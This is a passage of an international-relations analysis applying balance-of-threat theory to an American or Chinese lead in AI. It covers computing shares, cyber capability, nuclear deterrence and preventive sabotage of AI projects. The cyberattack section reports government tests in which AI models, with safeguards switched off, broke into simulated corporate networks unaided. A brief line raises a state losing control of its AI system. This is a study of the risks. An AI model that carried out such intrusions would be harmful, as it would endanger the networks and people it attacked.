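In Vasquez's account, Waltz made a risky prediction that balancing prevails wherever states want to survive and have no government above them. Walt found that states often don't balance against power, but he presented "balance of threat" as a refinement of the old theory. Vasquez thinks the phrase disguised a failed prediction. Schweller then argued that states often "bandwagon", or join the stronger side, for gain, and called his version "balance of interests". Michael Mastanduno later examined American policy after the Cold War. He found that balancing against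 threat explained security policy, while in trade the United States pursued its own advantage even where that did nothing to reassure possible challengers. He counted the trade result as support for balance-of-power theory. Vasquez complains that by then balancing against power, balancing against threat and bandwagoning all counted in realism's favour.

In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, Fiammenghi argues that because some realists think one dominant state keeps the peace, some version of realism will turn out to be right whether other states balance against a leader or live under it for a century.

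This is a fair complaint about realism as a school, but Walt's theory can be wrong even if other realist theories are right. Walt and Schweller contradict each other about how often states bandwagon, and evidence can count against either of them. They would be avoiding a test only if the same person held both views and used whichever suited the case.

Walt replied in the same journal with *The Progressive Power of Realism*. He argued that Lakatos's model of science is flawed, and that Vasquez's use of it would justify abandoning most social science. He also said that Vasquez had understated the variety of realist thought and overlooked relevant work, and he called Vasquez's treatment of Walt's writing "both inconsistent and demonstrably inaccurate."

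Vasquez answered Walt in the footnotes of his book. Walt had argued that even an ad hoc adjustment is an advance because it answers a puzzle. That is a weak defence, since every ad hoc adjustment answers the puzzle that prompted it. Walt had also accused Vasquez of calling the theory both a devastating challenge to Waltz and a mere relabelling of Waltz's theory. Vasquez replied that the evidence was devastating and the new label softened its effect, which is at least consistent. To show that Lakatos still mattered, Vasquez noted that Lakatos's entries in a citation index averaged 10.5 inches a year, but that measures his fame and is little evidence that he was right.

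Walt does better on whether the amendment predicts anything new. He offered two facts as novel: that states did not balance against the United States in the Cold War, and that Eastern Europe failed to balance against Germany and the Soviet Union in the 1930s. Vasquez can fairly say that the amendment was meant to explain these very failures. But Walt's theory also implies that a state's allies should drift away if it starts behaving aggressively, even if its power hasn't changed. Waltz's theory gives no reason to expect this, and history could show it to be false. Walt also applied an idea he had tested in the Middle East to four countries farther east, which he could not have done if it were a mere relabelling.

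So Walt has a good answer to the charge of rescue, but no comparable answer to the questions of how to weight the components of threat and how to observe intentions. A dispute about the philosophy of science couldn't have answered those questions.

### Is it still realism?

Legro and Moravcsik accept that Walt showed convincingly that states mostly form alliances to balance, but they deny that this is a victory for realism. On their definition, realists assume that states are rational actors with no authority above them, that their aims conflict, and that material resources decide who gets their way. A government's beliefs about another's intentions are separate from material factors. If Western Europeans thought the Soviet Union aggressive because of what its rulers wanted, the explanation belongs to liberal theories, which start from what different societies and governments want. If the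 cause was the Europeans' own habits of thought, it belongs to theories of collective belief. Walt doesn't specify which he means.

They also think Walt's test of his theory against ideology was too easy. He rejects the idea that governments simply ally with others who profess the same doctrine. But a more common idea is that states ally against ideologies that look aggressive, which his theory already includes under "intentions". Waltz objected instead that Walt had mistaken an imaginative application of the old theory for a new one.

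Five scholars wrote replies defending realism, and all of them objected that Legro and Moravcsik's definition of it was too restrictive. Legro and Moravcsik answered that they were classifying arguments as realist or not, and that people didn't need to be classified that way. Much of this dispute is about what the word "realist" should mean, which doesn't matter to a foreign ministry worried about another state's lead in AI.

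Their more serious point is that nearly every school of thought expects states to ally against what threatens them. "Why else would a rational government form a military alliance?" they ask. On its own, "states balance against threats" is therefore close to a truism. Walt's theory has content only because it names what makes a state threatening, so its value depends on how well he can specify the four factors.

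### What would it mean for threats to balance?

Two powers balance when they are about equally strong. In *Alliances, balance, and stability* (1991), the American alliance scholar Glenn Snyder asked what it would mean for threats to balance. Walt had written that threats are out of balance when the most threatening state or coalition is much more dangerous than the next. This seems to imply that they are in balance when both sides are equally dangerous. Snyder thought it odd to call a defender dangerous. By this definition, Britain and France would have balanced Hitler by becoming as menacing as he was.

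Walt could answer that objection by dropping the phrase, because his evidence concerns whom states ally against and doesn't require the two sides to end up equal. Snyder's other objection is harder to answer. Walt's wording doesn't separate a side's capabilities from its willingness to use them. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had considerable forces but didn't want to use them. Walt's factors describe how frightening a state looks to others and leave out the others' resolve. So even if the theory correctly identifies the state that a coalition will form against, it can't predict whether the coalition will be determined enough to matter.

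### How the choice of rule decides the AI case

A small example with invented numbers shows how the missing rule affects the question of a benign AI leader. Suppose a government scores a foreign state from 0 to 1 on each of Walt's factors, and that state then takes a commanding lead in AI.

| | Before the lead | With the lead | With the lead and no hostile intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
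| Offence | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Proximity | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hostile intent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Threat, as an average | 0.375 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Threat, as a product | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0 |

If threat is the average of the four scores, the lead raises it from 0.375 to 0.525. Perfectly good intentions would bring it down only to 0.475, so the leader's neighbours would still have more reason to balance than before. Intent would need half of the total weight for a complete absence of hostility to cancel the lead.

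If the government multiplies the scores instead, the lead more than doubles the threat, but the threat falls to zero when hostile intent is zero. The leader could bring the threat back to its old level by cutting its hostile-intent score from 0.2 to about 0.08.

Walt's text is consistent with either averaging the factors or multiplying them, and the Cold War doesn't help choose between the two, because both make the Soviet Union the greater threat to Western Europe. Canada is a more useful case. The United States scores near the top on power, offence and proximity, so even with no hostile intent, averaging would put its threat to Canada at around 0.75, while multiplying would put it at zero. Canada was a close American ally for decades, which favours multiplying. But it also had no other great power nearby to turn to, and a state with no alternative may go along with a neighbour it fears.

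Multiplying also helps the leader less than it seems to, because nobody can be sure of another state's intentions. Suppose a government thinks there is a 90% chance that the leader is harmless and a 10% chance that the leader's hostility is, or will become, 0.9. The expected hostility is then 0.09, which makes the threat about 0.013, slightly more than before the lead.

### What a fair test would need

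The first requirement is to fix the measures of threat and the rule for combining them before looking at the alliances used for the test. A researcher could choose them using the Middle Eastern cases and then apply them unchanged to Europe. Otherwise, the researcher can adjust the weights on the four factors until they fit a few dozen alliances, even if they don't predict the next one.

Evidence of what governments feared must come from sources other than their alliances. Intelligence estimates, cabinet minutes and war plans are good sources if officials wrote them before their government chose a side. War plans are especially useful, because armies seldom spend money preparing to fight a country that doesn't worry them. Speeches made after the treaty are much worse, since by then every government has reasons to praise its new ally and criticize the other side. Walt's account of Iran in 1946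 comes close to meeting this standard, because it relies on what Qavam was thinking and saying in the weeks before he threw the communists out. Ideally, the person scoring the fears would not know which alliance followed, but this is hard to arrange for a period like the 1930s, because historians already know the outcome.

The outcome, alignment, needs a definition too. Korolev (2024), in *The stadial model of alignment formation (SMAF)*, counts more than 30 interpretations of "alignment" in the literature and finds very few attempts to measure it objectively. He proposes a scale of stages that would at least let researchers rank partnerships by depth. Walt made this problem worse in 1988 by allowing that a state can balance against a power while staying on cordial terms with it. That is sensible for a small country, but it makes balancing hard to distinguish from hedging.

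Scholars also disagree about whose behaviour counts. Fiammenghi describes a case in which one state arms against a rising power and three others do nothing. Many scholars would say balancing failed, because most states didn't balance. Others would say it worked if the one state's effort was enough to restore a rough equality of power. Researchers have to choose between these criteria before testing the theory. They also have to set a time limit, because the result in cases like Napoleon's Europe depends on the end date.

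In AI, cases such as a country building its own data centres will be hard to classify. That could be internal balancing or ordinary industrial policy of the kind governments pursue in steel and cars. One workable rule would be to count it as balancing only where the government knowingly pays more, or accepts worse systems, to depend less on the leading state.

Finally, the theory has to be tested against explanations other than Waltz's. Legro and Moravcsik complain that realists mostly test their ideas against those of other realists. An explanation based on shared forms of government would also have predicted that Western Europe would side with Washington, so the most informative cases are those in which the nearer and stronger danger is a state with a similar government.

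Governments are still choosing how to respond to the American and Chinese leads, so researchers can record their scores before they know the result, which they could never do with the Cold War. If an AI leader's ability to attack rises sharply while other governments still describe the leader as harmless in their internal assessments, researchers who average the factors would predict that those governments will start paying to reduce their dependence on it, while researchers who multiply the factors would predict that they won't.

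## How much does an AI lead add to a state's overall power?

Of Walt's four factors, a lead in AI is most certain to raise aggregate power, but the size of the increase is much less certain. The lead could amount to slightly faster economic growth, or it could make one state too powerful for any coalition to counter, and other governments should respond very differently in these two cases.

### From AI to national power

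The most familiar way an AI lead adds to a state's power is through economic growth. If AI systems take over work that people used to do, companies can produce more with the same staff, and the government can tax the extra output and spend some of it on warships or foreign aid. Over twenty years, a state whose economy grows just one percentage point a year faster than its rival's gains more than a fifth relative to that rival.

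AI can also speed up research, which yields better medicines, materials and weapons. Research on AI itself is a special case because a better system helps build its successor.

The third route is cheaper military and administrative work. Intelligence agencies collect far more phone calls than their staff can translate, and tax offices audit only a small share of returns. A government with enough chips could get through much more of both. Population would then matter less as a source of power and chips would matter more, which would suit the United States, with about 340 million people, better than China, with 1.4 billion. (Weapons and cyberattack bear mainly on offensive capability.)

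How much of this power a government can use depends on its companies. Adam Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, while Washington put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. In late 2025 and early 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. It designated the company a supply chain risk, even though American forces were using its model in operations in Iran. In China the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and companies mostly follow it, so the same lead would probably give Beijing more usable power than Washington in peacetime. In a major war, though, the American government could compel its companies too.

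### Where the United States and China stand

Computing power is the easiest part of the lead to count. The research group Epoch AI estimates from customs records, in *Geopolitics of AI*, that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's share is smaller when chips are counted by owner rather than by location. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling.

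China can't easily make up the difference at home. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and that could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, roughly half of all the computing power ever sold is less than nine months old, so a country that lost its supply would fall behind within a year or two, however many chips it had at the start.

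The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller. On Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, which runs to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four.

Other measures suggest that the gap narrowed in 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reports benchmark comparisons by Bloomberg Intelligence that put Chinese models about 15% behind early in the year, 9% behind in May and around 3% behind after the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The article also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap at only 2.7% in March, when Bloomberg's figure was several times larger. The size of the gap therefore depends on the choice of tests.

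Percentage scores can also mislead because they cannot go above 100%. As the best models approach the top of a test, the models behind them catch up in points even if they are no closer in ability. The gap is wider on longer and harder tasks. Axios responded to the July release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, published the results of tests it had run with its British counterpart. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5.

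The trend could also reverse. In late November, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, was behind schedule with its next flagship model. Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad. The article relied on anonymous sources, but they gave specific reasons: American companies had become better at stopping distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one), and new American chip rules were about to make development harder.

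A state's share of computing power matters more to its aggregate power than a lead of a few months in model quality. A company trains a model once, but it needs chips for every task the model performs. If both countries had equally good models and the United States had seven times as many chips, it could have AI do roughly seven times as much work. Some of that work would be for foreign customers, so the United States' own advantage would be smaller.

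AI's effect on national output is much harder to measure. Building a data centre adds to gross domestic product even if nobody later becomes more productive by using it, so growth from construction can be mistaken for growth in productivity. Nobody can observe the same economy without AI for comparison. Revenue is a poor substitute, because a factory can benefit from running a free Chinese model while the model's maker earns nothing from it. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Yet DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, in the month to early October, according to China Daily.

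### Does a small lead grow?

Segal describes how a lead in AI models might become permanent. If building them keeps taking enormous amounts of energy, chips and money, and if advanced AI can be used to develop AI, the leaders will improve faster than everyone else. Countries such as Japan, India and the members of the European Union would then never catch up.

It is hard to judge how much power an AI lead adds from its length in months, because the gap in capability also depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the amount of research AI systems can do doubles every six months in both countries, and one country is six months behind. The leader can do twice as much research, and will still be able to do twice as much in two years. Now suppose AI speeds up AI research until the doubling time is one month. A country that is still six months behind is now six doublings behind, so the leader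 can do 64 times as much research, even though its lead in months hasn't changed.

Two things could prevent this. AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips, which software cannot produce quickly. The need for chips would slow the acceleration, although it would also favour the country with more of them. Followers also copy the leaders by reading published work, hiring people from the leading companies and distilling their models. According to Segal's figures, China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, so it is well placed to understand what it copies. But rivals cannot distil a system that a company keeps for its own research, and one would expect a company to do this with a system that was very good at improving AI.

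The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2021) argues in his doctoral thesis that the advantage goes to the country that spreads general-purpose technologies most widely, not to the one that invents them first. These technologies, such as electricity, have uses across the whole economy. Most scholars of rising powers, he writes, look instead for the country that dominates innovation in a few new industries and collects monopoly profits from them. Around 1900 Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by applying new ways of making machines in one industry after another. In the 1980s Japan beat American companies in memory chips and consumer electronics, but it never overtook the United States, where businesses adopted computers more quickly.

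Technologies spread slowly because users have to reorganise around them. *Engines of Power* (2021), which Ding co-wrote, describes how factories adopted electricity, with the main gains coming only after they gave each machine its own motor. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories did not see their big rise in productivity until the 1920s. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) concludes that if AI follows the same pattern, its effective spread will take decades and many further inventions.

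That forecast is older than the current systems, and AI has some advantages over electricity. It reached hundreds of millions of people within a few years, through phones and computers they already owned, and it can write much of the software that a business needs to use it. But a hospital or a ministry still has to change its rules and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and better models don't speed up those decisions.

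If Ding is right, China could gain more from AI than the United States while remaining several months behind. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models, which anyone can download and run, let China deploy AI cheaply in factories, logistics networks and robots. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. But Chinese companies have been slower than American ones to adopt cloud computing, and foreigners can download the open models too.

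The two arguments have opposite implications for other governments. If a lead in models compounds, they should fear even a small lead early, because by the time it shows up in economic statistics it will be too late to respond. If power comes from spreading the technology, a lead of a few months is little cause for fear by itself, and a worried government should watch how fast the leader's factories and offices are adopting AI and speed up adoption at home.

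Both arguments could be partly right. AI research takes place inside a handful of companies, which can use their own systems without waiting for the rest of the country to reorganise. The leader could therefore have extraordinary models for some years before its economy changed much. During that time, it would look much less dangerous in the usual statistics than it was.

### The security curve

More power does not always make a state safer, because it can frighten others into opposing it. Fiammenghi plotted a state's security, meaning its chance of survival, against its relative power, meaning its share of the capabilities in the system. On his curve, security rises, falls and then rises again as that share grows.

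While the state is still weak, any increase in power makes it safer, because it becomes a more useful ally and its rivals don't yet find it threatening enough to be worth organising against.

The curve turns down, meaning that a state's security starts to fall, once the state holds roughly one third of the system's military resources, a figure that Fiammenghi took from Levy and Thompson's study of Europe. By this point its allies have all the protection they need and begin to worry more about its control over them than about their enemies, so some leave. Neutral states join the other side because they realise that they will have to submit if the state wins. Germany, for example, was secure in 1887 because of Bismarck's treaties. By 1908 it was much stronger but much less safe, because Britain, France and Russia had drawn together.

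Beyond about 45% of all capabilities, the curve rises again. A state with more than half could defeat everyone else combined, and Fiammenghi sets the threshold a little lower because allies never pool their strength perfectly. Opposing such a state is futile, so others join it. In 2011 he agreed with Brooks and Wohlforth that the United States was already too strong to balance against, and he thought China was moving towards the first threshold.

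Fiammenghi discusses deception, ideology and gifts as ways for a state in the dangerous middle stretch to reduce opposition. His example of gifts that worked is American aid to Western Europe after 1945. Gifts are weaker as a long-term strategy, because the leader no longer needs to give them once it passes the second threshold, and states that see this coming have a reason to turn against it while they still can. Cheap access to a leader's AI systems could work the same way.

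The curve leaves out distance and conduct, which are most of what Walt added to Waltz's theory. Fiammenghi offers the one-third figure only as a first approximation.

### Where an AI leader would stand

The answer depends on how one measures power. With 72% of recent computing power, the United States would be far past the second threshold. Its share of the world's military spending was about 37% in 2024, which would put it in the dangerous middle, and its share of the world's economic output is about a quarter, which would put it in the safe early stretch. If one counts only the great powers, its share of military spending is about half. China has roughly a tenth of the computing power, an eighth of the military spending and a sixth of the output, so all three measures put it in the early stretch, where an AI lead ought to make it safer. Its neighbours may disagree, because China accounted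 for about half of all military spending in Asia and Oceania in 2024, and the region is the more relevant system for Vietnam or Japan.

How fast an AI leader gains power may matter as much as how much it already has. A state with a third of the system's power has half as much as everyone else combined, and a state with 45% has about 82% as much. To rise from the one-third threshold to the 45% threshold, a state's power must grow by about 64% relative to the rest. That takes 25 years if it outgrows them by 2% a year, and less than three years at 20%.

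Coalitions usually take more than three years to form. Germany passed its first major navy law in 1898, but Britain did not settle its colonial disputes with France until 1904 or with Russia until 1907. Fiammenghi notes that balancing can fail if the leader rises too fast for effective opposition. But no large economy has sustained growth of 20% a year. The fast case requires AI progress to compound and the resulting power to be put to use quickly outside the laboratory, and the history of electricity counts against such quick use.

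Other governments would struggle to tell which case they were in. Chips are fairly easy to track, since they pass through customs and sit in data centers that use as much electricity as a city, but even the chip figures are rough. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their numbers for China as lower bounds because information about Chinese computing is limited. Epoch AI estimates that computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips was smuggled into China through 2025.

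Models are harder to judge from outside than chips. Foreign testers can examine a system once a company releases it, but Segal points out that most knowledge of what these systems can do stays inside the companies, and that even their own governments may be unprepared for a breakthrough. The best warning signs would probably be indirect. A foreign government would have good reason to suspect that the lead was compounding if the leader's companies moved most of their chips from serving customers to research, or if they kept their best systems to themselves while each new release improved more than the last.

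## Does an AI lead make a state better able to attack?

Other governments have most reason to fear a leading state's growing power if that state can use it to hurt them. Walt counts offensive capability separately from aggregate power because wealth alone doesn't determine whether a state can invade or cripple a neighbour. For decades after 1945, Japan had one of the world's largest economies and almost no means of attacking anyone. North Korea is very poor but has enough artillery near the border to devastate Seoul.

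How much harm a given effort can do depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which compares the cost of attacking with the cost of stopping the attack. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) illustrates this with invented prices. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, offence has the advantage, because the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender must spend to stop them.

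An AI lead means that one side lacks the technology, but people usually judge whether a technology favours attack or defence by imagining that both sides have it. On the Western Front, where both sides had machine guns, the guns mostly protected the defender. At Omdurman in 1898, the invading British and Egyptian army had nearly all the machine guns. It killed about 10,000 Sudanese, lost about fifty of its own men and took the country. So a technology can make its first owner a threat to other states even if it favours defenders once it has spread.

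### Cyberattack

The evidence is best for cyberattacks, because government testers measure how well AI models carry them out. Britain's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and sets AI models to break into them. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December the institute had a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it on every completed run without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

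Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the newer model succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It cautions that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup mistake gave the model a head start. A government that leads in AI could presumably get a version without safeguards, so their absence matters little here. The missing security team matters more, because a foreign defence ministry has people looking for intruders.

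The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. Two later models substantially exceeded that trend. Even at the estimated pace, a country seven months behind the leader would have models that could complete tasks only about a third as long.

Followers catch up with any particular model. The AI Security Institute found that V4-Pro, an open model from DeepSeek, was comparable to an Anthropic model released five months earlier. In 2025, open models trailed by six to ten months. The institute warned that this result is not a prediction of whether open models will match the jumps made in spring 2026. In CAISI's July tests, Kimi K3 still fell well short of the best American models.

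Defenders can use the same models. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), notes that the ability to find flaws in software helps the developers who fix them as well as the attackers who exploit them. Developers used this ability heavily in 2026. Richard Horne, head of Britain's NCSC, said in November that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, had received fixes for more than a thousand flaws in one month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Horne still expected far more incidents.

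One reason AI may help attackers more than defenders is that a fix protects nobody until someone installs it. Web browsers update themselves within days, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, note that power and water systems can run unpatched software for years, because they cannot stop for maintenance or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. Another reason is that defenders have to be more careful. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, describes an argument made in September by Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker whose AI agent breaks something loses a few hours of work, while a hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its network might lose the use of that network.

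In September, officials had seen record numbers of fixes and no comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and many attackers used cheap open models.

Most of this evidence is about attacks on organisations that neglect basic security. A leading state would be attacking well-defended targets, with a model that nobody else could match for a period. During that period, its own software companies and power suppliers could also use the model to find and fix their flaws. Other countries would receive the fixes to software they share with the leader, but they could not search their own banking or railway systems as thoroughly. Early access therefore improves both the leader's attack and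 its defence, which widens the gap between what it can do to others and what they can do to it. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle powers as anxious about this kind of advance, and China's top intelligence official has also expressed concern.

A blackout doesn't take territory or replace a government, so cyberattack would threaten sovereignty more directly if it prepared the way for other forces. The American political scientist James Fearon considers this in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND. If one side could clear every intruder from its own networks while disabling the other side's military communications, its conventional forces would gain a large advantage, at least for a while. If both sides could get into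 each other's networks, neither could be sure that its own weapons would work in a war, which Fearon thinks might even discourage governments from starting one.

### Drones, targeting and planning

AI could also improve the weapons that armies use to take or hold ground, by finding targets faster and steering drones without a pilot. Fearon guesses that this will favour defenders. Attackers have to move across open ground, where better sensors can detect them, while defenders can stay hidden. Drones have helped Ukraine stop Russian advances.

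Drones also helped Azerbaijan to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon attributes the outcome in both cases to which side exploited the technology early. Early use would matter greatly in a war over Taiwan too. Better targeting could let China disable American bases and ships at the start of an invasion, or let the United States and Taiwan sink the landing fleet as it crossed the strait. A technology that favours defenders in general would do little to protect Taiwan if China had a much better version of it.

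Better AI doesn't remove every limit on military planning. Fearon gives the example of a general who privately tosses a coin to choose the direction of attack, a choice no computer can predict before the order goes out. Putting good ideas into practice also takes factories, training and thousands of small decisions about who does what. He therefore suspects that the largest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry more efficient. That would favor China, which already makes most of the world's small drones and could turn a modest lead in AI models, or even a tie, into weapons faster than the United States could.

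### What a decisive lead would be

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could get its way against all rivals and keep doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in a 2014 book about superintelligence, or AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all mental work.

Hendrycks directs an AI safety charity, and his colleagues are a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. They distinguish two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance" a state could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example by destroying a country's infrastructure in a sudden cyberattack. With a "strategic monopoly" it could overcome nuclear deterrence too, either by finding all of a rival's submarines and missile launchers or by shooting down any missiles the rival fired.

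*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how a state could gain a strategic monopoly by using AI to do AI research, so that its lead compounds. In the paper's example, 10,000 copies of a system each work at 100 times the speed of a human researcher. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into one year. The paper compares a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. That comparison leaves out the many thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other nearby peoples who fought beside Cortés because they feared the Aztecs more than the Spanish. Pergamon and Rhodes had likewise sided with Rome against nearer powers they feared more.

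Pimpale makes a more detailed argument based on cost. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to find its submarines and mobile launchers, destroy its silos, and stop any missile that survives. He argues that this may be physically possible but has always been too expensive. He thinks AI could cut the cost of designing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford radar satellites that detect submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

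Pimpale's own figures suggest that a tenfold cut would be hard. Research and administration make up between half and two-thirds of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the companies would also have to cut the cost of building and launching by at least two-thirds. Pimpale argues that much of that cost is office work too, and that parts are expensive mainly because of design and testing. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. Even a tenfold cut would only bring the cost of his $10 million interceptor down to that of the $1 million missile it has to stop. He also assumes that the rival's costs don't fall, which seems unlikely if its models are only a few months behind.

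### Would nuclear retaliation survive?

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the ways an attacker could remove this ability. They think AI will help with each one but probably won't be enough to make any of them work.

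Submarines are the hardest targets, and a single one that survives might carry as many as 200 warheads. Radar doesn't work through seawater, sound travels badly in a noisy ocean, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the other side can jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines from decoys.

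AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, the lorries on which Russia and China carry some of their missiles. The United States probably already has more satellite images than its analysts can examine, and software that narrowed the search would greatly reduce the area it had to bomb. But the defender can counter this cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building dummy lorries or driving faster.

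Missile defence is the least cost-effective route. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's. An attack on the command network could delay retaliation, but he regards this route as the most uncertain because outsiders know little about how well these networks would resist AI-assisted intrusion. But some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed.

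The attacker also has to succeed against every target at once. If it has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99% chance against each. It could never rehearse the operation, so it couldn't know whether it had reached that figure.

Winter-Levy describes a long-standing view in the US government that destroying most of an enemy's weapons is worthwhile, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Most academic specialists disagree, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be catastrophic. This disagreement matters more for China than for Russia. China has a much smaller arsenal and its submarines mostly stay near home, while American submarines can use the open ocean. China therefore has more reason to fear an American AI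 lead than the United States has to fear a Chinese one.

Fearon adds that a frightened nuclear state could always find another way to deliver a bomb. It could hide weapons on the seabed, smuggle them in with illegal drugs, or put its submarines in a large lake where no enemy ship could follow. He compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side wins, and a dispute between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more can outbid the richer one. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, but they haven't been able to make it give up its bombs.

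This reassuring case is weakest on timing, and Winter-Levy accepts that the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. Some countermeasures, such as hanging up nets, take days, but designing a quieter submarine takes many years. The Soviet Union adapted slowly during the Cold War, and for a period between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

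Only nine states can also deter an attack with their own nuclear weapons. Germany, Japan, Brazil and Vietnam have none. Germany and Japan rely on American weapons for protection, and would have no deterrent of their own if the United States led in AI and became threatening. Fearon's argument shows that a leader probably couldn't dominate China or Russia, but it gives little reassurance to the states that would make up most of any counter-coalition, some of which might decide they need nuclear weapons.

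### Would rivals attack first?

A state that expects to lose to a rival may prefer to start a preventive war, which is a war begun now to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear attack before it could arm.

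*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts a form of deterrence similar to nuclear mutual assured destruction, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It argues that a state's bid for dominance through AI would endanger every other major power, whether the bid succeeded or the state lost control of its system. Because data centres are easier to sabotage than to protect, the other powers would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would deter states from making an outright bid. The possible responses escalate from spying to covertly corrupting a model's training, openly attacking a data centre's cooling or power, bombing the building, and wider hostilities. According to the paper, burying data centres wouldn't help much, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage it in the meantime.

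Sabotage would work only if rivals could see a dangerous project in time, but the early stages of AI that improves itself would take place in software inside a company. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on espionage and inspections to detect such projects. Pimpale thinks sabotage is useful only early, because a leader that is far enough ahead already has its powerful systems.

Karl Mueller of RAND raises further doubts in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. The American AI industry is large and spread among many companies, so stopping it by force would take an assault big enough to risk nuclear war. Smaller attacks are easier to deny but do less damage. China's leaders may also not want to stop American research. They could let the Americans go first, copy the results and try to apply them better, in which case sabotage would damage the research they planned to copy.

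Precedent also suggests that large attacks are unlikely. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States considered striking China before China had the bomb but decided against it. Spying, small-scale sabotage and pressure on chip supplies therefore seem much more likely between Washington and Beijing than preventive war. A country without nuclear weapons would be in more danger if it seemed about to take the lead in AI, but none is close.

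### Opposition to an advantage nobody can get

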